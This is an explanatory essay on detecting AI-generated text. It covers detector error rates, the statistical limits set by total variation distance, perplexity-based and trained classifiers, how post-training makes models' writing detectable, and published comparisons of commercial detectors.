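# Can AI-Generated Text Be Detected Deterministically at Scale?

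## What would it mean to detect AI-generated text deterministically?

AI text detection means determining whether a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote a given text. Teachers want to know this about essays, journal editors about peer reviews, shopping sites about product reviews, and Wikipedia's administrators about new articles. Demand grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several companies now sell detectors. People naturally want a *deterministic* detector, one that involves no guesswork. Whether such a detector is possible depends largely on what "deterministic" means, and also on how a model produces text.

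### How a model writes, and how a detector scores

A language model predicts the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the opening "So long and thanks for" and show a model giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws a random number and picks a word according to those probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. It adds the word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position, where "the" now has 0.77. Then it does the same again, until the text is finished. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

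The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. The same opening continues differently on roughly two runs out of three, so a checker has no fixed output to look up. The individual words don't identify a model either, because a person could have written them. A model that completes the phrase as *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* has reproduced the title of a 1984 Douglas Adams novel. Over a few hundred words, however, a model's choices may show tendencies that human choices usually don't, and a detector measures those tendencies.

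The detector's output is typically a score, say from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely AI. Somebody then has to pick a threshold, the score at which a text gets flagged. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two possible mistakes in terms of the score *s* and the threshold *τ*:

- False-positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a person wrote the text)
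- False-negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given that AI wrote the text)

Raising a detector's threshold lowers its false-positive rate, but it also raises the share of AI-generated text the detector misses, or at best leaves that share unchanged. When Jabarian and Imas raised the threshold of the commercial detector OriginalityAI from 0.1 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, and the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that it missed rose from 30% to 42%.

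OpenAI's own early detector makes a convenient worked example. The company released it free of charge in January 2023, and OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gave its error rates on a "challenge set" of English texts. Per hundred texts of each kind, they come to this:

| Who wrote the text | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI (100 texts) | 26 (correct) | 74 (false negatives) |
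| A person (100 texts) | 9 (false positives) | 91 (correct) |

These numbers are poor, even though OpenAI had set the threshold to keep false positives low. The table also assumes that AI wrote half of the texts. If that share, called the base rate, is lower, a larger proportion of the flagged texts will be human-written.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", but it is a poor guide to current detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) pooled 24 public datasets and compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose models that were simply asked who had written each document. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the English human-written ones. OpenAI's classifier had caught 26%, with a 9% false-positive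 rate. The comparison is loose, because the texts were different and one of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but a different test set is unlikely to explain away an improvement this large.

### Repeatable, rule-based, or guaranteed

In computer science, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this definition and explains why language models so often fail to meet it. Their output can vary even at "temperature 0", a setting that makes the model always take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions,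 so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

People now use chat models as detectors, and a few of a model's verdicts can change when it is given the same prompt again. Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026 to see whether three leading models were relying on dates. At most four of each model's 190 verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt.

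Engineers can fix this, and Thinking Machines explain how, but a repeatable detector isn't necessarily accurate. A program that prints "AI" for every input is perfectly repeatable, yet it can't distinguish AI text from human text. Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source classifier that its developers had built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It flagged between 90% and 98% of the human passages as AI-generated at every threshold they tried. Because a classifier like this involves no random draw, running it again would have produced the same errors.

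People also call a check deterministic when an explicit rule decides the result. English Wikipedia has something close to such a rule. Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes how, in August 2025, Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators may delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contains wording typical of a chatbot answering its user. A simple program could apply a similar rule by flagging every text that contains "as a large language model". It would give the same result for the same text every time, and anyone could see why.

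It also wrongly flags a journalist who quotes the phrase in an article about the rule, and it misses any chatbot essay whose user deleted the phrase. Subtler signs have a similar problem. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a longer guide to the habits of AI prose, but they warn in it that none of these habits is exclusive to AI, since models learned to write from Wikipedia and other human text, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*. The deletion rule is probably still sensible. Heise gives the criterion's name as "Unreviewed machine-generated content", and a leftover chatbot phrase is fairly good evidence that nobody reviewed the text.

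Deterministic detection in the strict sense requires much more than either of these, because the verdict must be guaranteed correct. An excellent track record doesn't provide that guarantee. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English human documents on which Desai and colleagues measured false positives. By the usual rule of thumb, though, zero errors in *n* trials is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true error rate as high as 3/*n*, which here is about 0.03%. Even that bound applies only to documents like those tested.

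For some texts, no improvement in the detector would help. OpenAI gave the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. There is only one correct list, so a person and a model would produce identical text. A program that sees only the text and always gives the same output for the same input must give both lists the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. It is harder to say how far this applies to ordinary prose, where there are many ways to say the same thing.

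The alternative to a guarantee is probabilistic detection, which estimates how strongly the evidence favours AI authorship and is wrong at some rate. People confuse three claims about detection that can all be true: it is *impossible* for the list of primes, it was *unreliable* with OpenAI's classifier, and it is *probabilistic but useful* with the best current detectors on the kinds of text in those 24 datasets.

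### Style, marks and records

Besides the style of the text, a checker can use two other kinds of evidence. The company that runs the model can add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a checker can detect with a secret key. Or somebody can keep a record, such as a log of everything the model produced or a signed statement of where a document came from.

Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* pointed out in 2023 that a plagiarism checker can produce the source a student copied, whereas an AI detector has no source to confirm its result. An accused student can dispute a plagiarism match by comparing the two texts, but it's much less clear how anyone would dispute a score of 0.93. A record of a text's origin could supply the missing source. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it said it was now researching "provenance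 techniques", meaning ways to establish where a text came from.

Watermarks and logs work only if the model's operator cooperates. If a text has no watermark and appears in no log, it may have come from a person or from a model whose operator uses neither.

### AI-generated by how much?

Even with a complete record of every keystroke and prompt, it would not always be clear whether to call a text AI-generated, because people often ask models to work on existing text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied. These requests range from "Fix any mistakes", which changes some spelling and grammar, to instructions that keep the ideas but replace most of the sentences.

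When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has a single author. Thai and colleagues argue that words can't sensibly be attributed to either one when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, because the person's ideas remain in every sentence the model rewrote. Their detector therefore estimates the amount of AI editing on a continuous scale.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a complete record of how texts were written. In the study, 99 people wrote in an editor that logged each keystroke, prompt and AI suggestion, and the researchers kept 362 texts. On average, about half of a text's tokens came from the AI, and authorship switched between person and machine some 23 times. With a log like this, anyone can compute the AI's share exactly and call a text "AI" if the share reaches some cut-off. This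 cut-off defines the correct label, which a detector then tries to predict using a separate threshold of its own. But nothing in the log determines whether the cut-off should be 10% or 50%. The study varied it within that range and measured detectors by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. One detector's score moved by at least 0.07 on every dataset and by as much as 0.8 on one.

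Differences like these make published accuracy figures harder to interpret. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, although the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the correct label for those texts depends on which definition is used, the researchers left Pangram unscored on them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) faced the same issue with essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false-positive rates were higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) set its own threshold,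 calling a book's AI text "substantial" if the detector flagged more than 25% of its passages. That threshold seems reasonable, but 15% or 40% might have been reasonable too.

A percentage doesn't capture everything that institutions care about, either. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's creator from its editor. A model might polish a student's essay, or a student might roughen a model's essay to escape detection. Academic policies often allow the first but not the second, though both essays might contain similar amounts of AI wording. English Wikipedia's March 2026 ban on using language models to write articles makes exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translating an article from another language's Wikipedia. A detector could correctly identify the wording of such a translation as AI-generated, but that wouldn't show whether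 the article broke the ban.

"Is this AI-generated?" often has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies how much AI involvement counts, and what kind. Better detectors won't settle that, because it is a policy decision. A narrower question, such as "Did a model write all of this prose?", has a yes-or-no answer whether or not anyone can find it out.

### Cheap checks and writers who adapt

Doing this for millions of texts adds two constraints. The first is that each check must be cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking a thousand documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1, at standard prices. A million documents would cost $27,000 or $376,000. A university could probably afford either for its students' essays, but a platform that receives a million long posts every day probably could not. Researchers already limit their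 checks to save money. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on at most 750 words from each of 20,100 sampled web pages, because the company bills by the word. Dycke and colleagues left both of their commercial detectors out of one comparison because including them would have cost over $1,500.

The second constraint is that writers may adapt. A detector's error rate describes its performance on a particular set of texts, and a student who expects a check has good reason to hand in something different. OpenAI warned in 2023 that people could edit AI text to evade its classifier, and said it was "unclear whether detection has an advantage in the long-term". Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race that also involves humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors are less likely to flag it. They recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to stress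 tests for banks, so that users can reset their thresholds as conditions change.

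## Can the words alone settle who wrote a text?

The list of 1,000 primes is an extreme case of a general problem. If a student and a chatbot happen to write the same 300 words, a detector that always gives the same verdict on the same text must be wrong about one of the copies. Randomizing the verdict wouldn't help. If the detector flagged the passage 60% of the time, it would be wrong about the student's copy 60% of the time and the chatbot's copy 40% of the time.

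In principle, either a person or a language model could have written nearly any text. A model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, so it could produce any sequence of words unless its operator rules out the unlikely tokens. A detector could be certain that AI wrote a passage only if no person could have written it. To say that of ordinary prose would be "an audacious claim" (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*).

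This rules out a guaranteed verdict, but it doesn't show that errors are common. A model could in theory write a page of an unpublished 1870 diary word for word, but the chance is so small that an archivist can ignore it. A detector's minimum error rate depends on how likely each source, human or model, is to produce the texts that both could produce.

### Measuring the overlap

Imagine a homework question with only four possible answers, which students and a chatbot give with these probabilities:

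| Answer | Student | Chatbot | Chatbot ÷ student |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| C | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| D | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The usual measure of how far apart two such columns are is the total variation distance, or TV. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each text, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

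TV = ½ Σ |P_AI(*x*) − P_human(*x*)|

For the four answers, TV is ½ × (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.45) = 0.60. A TV of 0 means the two sources produce every text equally often, and a TV of 1 means they have no text in common. TV is also the largest possible gap between how often the two sources produce a text from the same set. Here the set with the largest gap is C and D, which the chatbot gives 80% of the time and students give 20% of the time, a gap of 60 percentage points.

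The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio, and the best possible detector flags every text whose ratio exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 1, it flags C and D, so it catches 80% of the chatbot's answers and wrongly flags 20% of the students'. With a threshold of 5, it flags only D, so it catches 50% of the chatbot's answers and wrongly flags 5% of the students'. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other rule catches more at the same false-positive rate.

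Schnell derives the resulting minimum error. The best rule picks the more likely source for each text, so it is wrong whenever the text came from the less likely one. If half of all texts come from AI, its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), which is 20% for the homework question. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real essays, so detectors can only approximate the likelihood ratio. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to the minimum error, but not below it.

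### The bound on every detector

A detector's flagged texts are themselves a set of texts, so the gap between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags can't exceed TV. In other words, at any threshold:

share of AI text caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the most common summary of a detector's performance. The curve plots the share of AI text caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

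The inequality puts a ceiling over the curve. As the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 1 − TV, the ceiling climbs from TV to 1, and the area under that stretch is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2. After that the ceiling stays flat at 1, which adds an area of TV. The sum is the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Some values show what this means in practice:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text any detector can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
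|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

With a TV of 0.1, even the best detector is only slightly better than guessing. At a TV of 0.5, the AUROC ceiling is 0.875, but every detector limited to a 1% false-positive rate still misses at least 49% of the AI text. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector may fall short of the ceiling. For the homework question, the ceiling is 0.92, but the likelihood-ratio test has an AUROC of only 0.84.

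The theorem is correct, but it doesn't give the value of TV for real text. The inequality is more informative when used to infer a minimum TV from a detector's results. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and wrongly flags almost no human ones, TV must be at least about 0.97. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon did that in the tests by Desai and colleagues, so the human and AI texts in those datasets must have been very far apart. OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, which shows only that TV was at least 0.17 on its test set. TV could have been 0.2 or 0.99, because a poor detector can fail on texts that a good one would separate easily.

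### Which humans?

So far, a single column of probabilities has represented all human writing, but writers differ, and a checker usually doesn't know how the suspected person normally writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to each student separately. Suppose that for 10% of students, the TV between their own essays and the model's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves. Even if it never wrongly flags anyone else, its average false-positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%.

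A university might instead insist that no student face a false-positive rate above 1%. If even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the model's, the detector can then catch at most 6% of AI essays. This problem would remain even if models never improved.

Garland chose these figures as an illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that much like a model. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that few do, at least among the writers in their datasets. If Pangram caught 97% of AI texts with a true false-positive rate no higher than 0.03%, the same arithmetic implies that at most about one writer in 3,000 was within 0.05 of the AI texts. But the proportion could be much higher in a particular class. Garland expects more overlap on a constrained task, such as a 500-word summary of an article, than on an essay that relates a theory to the student's own life.

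A low average false-positive rate can also hide a serious problem for a few people. Suppose a model writes exactly like one person in a thousand and unlike everybody else. Its total variation distance from human writing as a whole is 0.999, so a detector could catch all of its output with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But the false positives would all fall on the people who write like the model, and the detector would flag everything they wrote.

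Collecting more evidence than a single finished text can help. Schnell compares a detector with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question based on the previous answers. A teacher can do the same by asking a student to defend an argument or apply it to a new example. The limit of ½ × (1 − TV) still holds for the whole conversation, but the teacher can choose questions that make TV larger. The student's answers are weaker evidence of who typed the essay than of whether the student understands it, which is often what the teacher wants to know.

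### Many texts from one source

A checker may also have many texts by the same writer. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, using the example of a social media account that might be a bot. If each post contains a little evidence, hundreds of posts together may contain enough to tell whether the account is a bot.

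Suppose that 60% of a model's posts and 50% of human posts have some feature, and that this is the most useful difference between them, so TV is 0.1. A checker can learn very little from one post. Among 530 independent posts, however, a bot would have about 318 with the feature and a person about 265. Chance typically shifts each count by about 11 or 12. A checker who puts the cut-off halfway between 265 and 318 will therefore misjudge either kind of account only about 1% of the time.

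Chakraborty and colleagues use the same kind of counting in their proof. If each text has a given TV, the number of independent texts *n* required to reach a target AUROC is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1/TV²) × ln(2 / (1 − AUROC))

For an AUROC of 0.99, this gives about 21 texts at a TV of 0.5, 530 at 0.1, and 53,000 at 0.01. Halving the TV quadruples the number of texts. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since the proof assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling, and the homework example shows that it may not. Even so, as long as the TV isn't exactly zero, enough independent texts will separate the two sources with any reliability short of certainty, because the TV between whole collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

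Silva (2026), in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible*, presents almost the same mathematics as bad news, because the advantage from extra texts grows only with the square root of their number. This is consistent with Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, since if the advantage grows with √*n*, the number of texts needed grows with 1/TV². Whether that is encouraging depends on what is being checked, because a busy social media account may well have 530 posts, but a student may hand in only one essay.

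The sentences of that essay aren't independent samples, because they share a topic and an author, and each one follows from the last. If a writer opens with a formal sentence, a formal second sentence adds little new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences using a number *ρ*, which runs from 0 for independent sentences to 1 when the earlier sentences fully determine what to expect next. Dependence raises the number of sentences required. When every sentence in a text depends on all the earlier ones, their proof works only if *ρ* is less than about half of TV. At a TV of 0.1, *ρ* would have to be below 0.05, which seems unrealistically low for an essay.

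Longer essays may still be easier to judge. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, as Schnell notes, but how much it helps is an empirical question. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a formula for longer texts that assumes they consist of independent parts. In that formula, making a share *α* of the machine text human-like reduces the useful distance from TV to (1 − *α*) × TV. If half of the text is human-like, the detector needs four times as much text for the same accuracy.

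The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support the general trend but probably exaggerate it. Using news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, they estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 58% to 97% when they compared texts by six-word sequences instead of single words. But they had only about 500 passages of each kind per dataset, and most six-word sequences occur just once in so small a sample, so even two sets of human passages would look very different by this measure. In another test, a classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. Under a simple bell-curve model of the scores, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 81%, so something besides the extra evidence probably contributed.

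### Are models converging on human writing?

The pessimistic case assumes that TV shrinks as models improve. The main reason to expect this is the way developers train them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. Lowering its prediction error also lowers its KL divergence from that text, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A result called Pinsker's inequality then limits TV:

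TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Silva concludes that training pushes every detector towards a coin flip, and *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) likewise describes detection as a transient phenomenon. The inequality is correct, but it is much weaker than it looks for texts of ordinary length, because the KL divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose the model's average loss per token is only 0.01 above the lowest possible value, measured in the usual natural-logarithm units. Over 500 tokens, KL is 5 and the inequality gives an upper limit of 1.6 for TV, which rules out nothing because TV can never exceed 1.

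Pinsker's inequality guarantees a TV below 0.1 for a text of that length only if the excess loss falls to 0.00004 per token. Silva cites estimates that KL falls as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.34. Even at the fastest of those rates, reducing the excess loss from 0.01 to 0.00004 through size alone would take more than 20 doublings of model size. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so TV might be small well before then, but this argument doesn't show that it is.

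Sadasivan and colleagues looked for direct evidence of convergence. There are far too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer than smaller ones to the web text OpenAI had trained them on. Small neural networks trained to imitate artificial three-token sequences showed the same pattern. This is some support for convergence, but sorting tokens into five groups discards most of the differences between texts, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

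Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a stronger result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider checkers of limited size that compare a stretch of *k* tokens from the model with the real continuation of the same opening. If such a checker could tell the two apart, somebody could use it to adjust the model's probabilities and lower its prediction error. A slightly larger network could build in that adjustment. So if making the network slightly larger barely lowers the error, no checker within the size limit can tell the two apart much better than chance, whatever it looks for.

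The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and it assumes that training finds the lowest possible error for each model size. The required size also grows with the length of the stretch of text and the size of the detector, so the theorem doesn't imply that any existing model can evade a large detector given a whole essay. Cao and Vempala also describe a kind of text on which next-token models should fail. A person can multiply two large primes and write "The prime factors of N are p and q", where N is the product and p and q are the primes. A model completing that sentence has to factor N, which is probably infeasible if the primes are large enough, while a detector only has to multiply p and q to check the answer.

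The biggest gap in all these arguments is that they concern models that have only been pretrained, while most people use models that have been trained further. In this later stage, called post-training, developers teach the pretrained "base" model to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Post-training rewards the polished, orderly style of an assistant rather than similarity to human writing in general.

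*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. Both continued the same human-written openings, taken from news articles, fiction, college essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and the continuations were kept close to the human originals in length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models', and GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The researchers also measured how much of each text consisted of word sequences found in a large collection of older, mostly human text. In every genre, the share was highest for human writing, lower for base models and lowest for post-trained models.

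They then found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated post-trained behaviour from base behaviour. Suppressing this direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by at least 73 percentage points in 8 of the 11 models, which is good evidence that post-training causes much of what Pangram detects.

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between base and instruction-tuned models. When Llama-3-8B continued human-written sentences, the detector Pangram gave the base model's text an average 98.8% probability of being human, compared with 17.1% for the instruction-tuned version. Further training on ordinary web text made the instruction-tuned model look much more human again. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which doesn't rely on detectors, also found that a base model came closest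 to human style overall. In one of its comparisons, instruction tuning made little difference to informational writing but moved fiction further from human style.

Base-model text still seems quite different from human text, even though Pangram and GPTZero mostly fail to detect it. Those detectors may have learned the habits of assistants and overlooked other differences. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on text from both base and post-trained models that was right 97.33% of the time in the base-model test. If half of the test texts were human, that accuracy implies a TV of at least about 0.95. The dataset was small, and the result may not hold for other models.

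Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) argues that detection will keep working because even a very capable model is "a single author making decisions" and has habits that a detector can learn. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its main example is one short story by Claude Mythos Preview that its detector caught. Still, the argument is reasonable. A model could write as well as any person and remain easy to detect, because writing well doesn't make a distinctive style harder to recognise. Better writing lowers TV only if the model also varies its style about as much as people do.

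The weak point is the assumption of a single author, since users can retrain many models to write like somebody else. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o further on human tweets. A classifier detected every tweet the original model wrote from a topic alone, but its accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on the most evasive retrained version. The researchers had trained the classifier on the same kind of tweets it was judging, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the drop. More likely, the retrained model's tweets were closer to human ones, though even an ordinary tweet is so short that it gives a detector little evidence.

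## How do detectors work, and how often are they right about undisguised text?

Most detectors approximate the likelihood ratio in one of two ways. Some measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Others are neural network classifiers trained on many labelled examples of human and AI text.

### Measuring predictability

A language model can score a text as well as write one. The program goes through the text and notes, at each position, the probability the model had given to the word that actually came next. Suppose two texts continue "The results of the study" as follows, with made-up probabilities:

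| Continuation | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| suggest that more research | 0.30, 0.80, 0.10, 0.60 | 2.9 |
| annoyed almost everyone involved | 0.001, 0.02, 0.25, 0.10 | 38 |

Perplexity summarises the *n* probabilities in one number:

Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

The first four probabilities multiply to 0.0144, which gives a perplexity of 0.0144^(−1/4), or 2.9. That is about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely words each time. For the other continuation, the product is 0.0000005 and the perplexity is 38. A chatbot mostly produces words that its own model rates as likely, so low perplexity is evidence that AI wrote the text, though four words are far too few to judge.

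The average surprise of a text can hide how much the surprise varies from sentence to sentence. A person might write three plain sentences and then a strange one, while a chatbot's sentences tend to be more evenly predictable. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested several detectors, GPTZero relies on both perplexity and this variation, which is called "burstiness".

One problem with plain perplexity is that the detector doesn't see the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about a tax audit on Mars, the poem will contain improbable words because the request was improbable. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which *SnapJudge* (2026) uses as baselines, get around this by comparing a text's likelihood under different language models. Binoculars defines the surprise of a word as −ln *p* and calculates:

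Score = average surprise of the actual words ÷ average surprise to expect if a second model had chosen the words

Suppose the Mars poem's average surprise is 3.6, and the average would have been 4.0 if a second model had chosen the word at each position. The score is 3.6 divided by 4.0, or 0.9. A person's poem on the same subject might have an average surprise of 4.8 and a score of 1.2. The lower score suggests that AI wrote the first poem, even though both poems are full of unlikely words.

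These methods need no labelled training data, and anyone can run them on an open-weight model. Their main weakness is that people also write predictable text. *Pangram is good* (Wheeler, 2026) mentions that GPTZero labelled the US Constitution as AI-generated. A likely reason is that models saw so many copies of it in training that they can predict almost every word. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* (2026) reproduces a comparison in which Binoculars caught 94.4% of plain AI texts, GPTZero 95.6% and Pangram 100%. Catch rates don't account for false positives, but Pangram also outperforms the perplexity methods in tests that do.

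### Training a classifier on pairs

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes how developers usually build a classifier. They collect texts that people wrote before 2022, when few writers could have used a chatbot, and ask a language model to write a counterpart to each one with the same content. They then train a neural network to label each text as human or AI, adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Pairing the texts keeps the network from relying on differences in subject or genre. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the AI examples were essays, it could label every example correctly by learning to recognise restaurant reviews.

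Pangram says its initial dataset was enough for about 99% accuracy but not for 99.999%. Most human texts are easy to classify, so adding more of them at random does little to improve the model. The company ran its model over large collections of human writing, added the texts it wrongly flagged as AI-generated to the training set, and trained the model again. It repeated this several times and says the false-positive rate ended up near zero. It also calibrated Pangram 3.1 so that a false positive would be five times less likely than a false negative.

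A classifier like this can label parts of a document separately. *Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026) explains how the latest generation works, based on the company's model card. The program cuts the document into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and labels every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It then smooths the labels into runs of about two sentences or more. It labels the whole document "human" if at least 90% of the characters are in human passages, "AI" if at least 80% are in AI-generated passages, and "mixed" otherwise.

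Pangram 4's accompanying score is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted", so a score of 0.62 doesn't mean there is a 62% chance that AI wrote the passage. According to the model card, the "high", "medium" and "low" confidence ratings aren't calibrated probabilities.

General-purpose chat models have recently become a third option. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o (2024) labelled the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. These models can also explain their labels, which Pangram can't, but the explanations may contain bad reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date before 2022 in a text as proof that a human wrote it. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy was 80% overall but 35% when it used this reasoning.

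### The test by Jabarian and Imas

Jabarian and Imas published the best-known independent comparison of commercial detectors in August 2025. They took 1,992 human passages from public datasets, all written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same subject and of similar length. The researchers then ran both sets of passages through Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and the old open-source RoBERTa classifier.

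The table below shows the results with every detector's threshold set to 0.5. The averages in the last column weight the four AI models equally.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, by model | Average missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 1.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 1.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 18.7% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | 1.1% |

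RoBERTa missed the fewest AI passages because it flagged nearly everything. Pangram missed slightly more than GPTZero but flagged no human passages. OriginalityAI almost always gave AI passages higher scores than human ones, but it missed many Claude-written novel excerpts because they scored below 0.5, though still well above the human excerpts. When Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold of 0.003 for novels, OriginalityAI missed only 0.2% of the excerpts by Claude Opus 4.

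The paper's main results use thresholds chosen like this. For each detector and genre, the researchers picked the threshold that maximised the share of AI text caught minus the false-positive rate, on the same passages they then reported. This is a fair way to see what a detector could achieve, but it flatters all of them, because an ordinary user has no labelled set of texts on which to choose a threshold. The table gives each detector's worst false-positive rate in any genre of that length, followed by its worst miss rate for any genre and model:

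| Detector | Long (novels, résumés) | Medium (news, blogs) | Short (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 1.0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 0.5% / 3.2% | 1.0% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 7.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 2.1% | 2.2% / 4.5% |

The human Amazon reviews averaged 80 words and the novel excerpts 967, so the decline on short texts fits the expectation that less text means less evidence. Jabarian and Imas also tested passages under 50 words. On these, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Pangram also missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, which was two of only nine, judging by the percentages. OriginalityAI returned a length error instead of a score for some of these texts.

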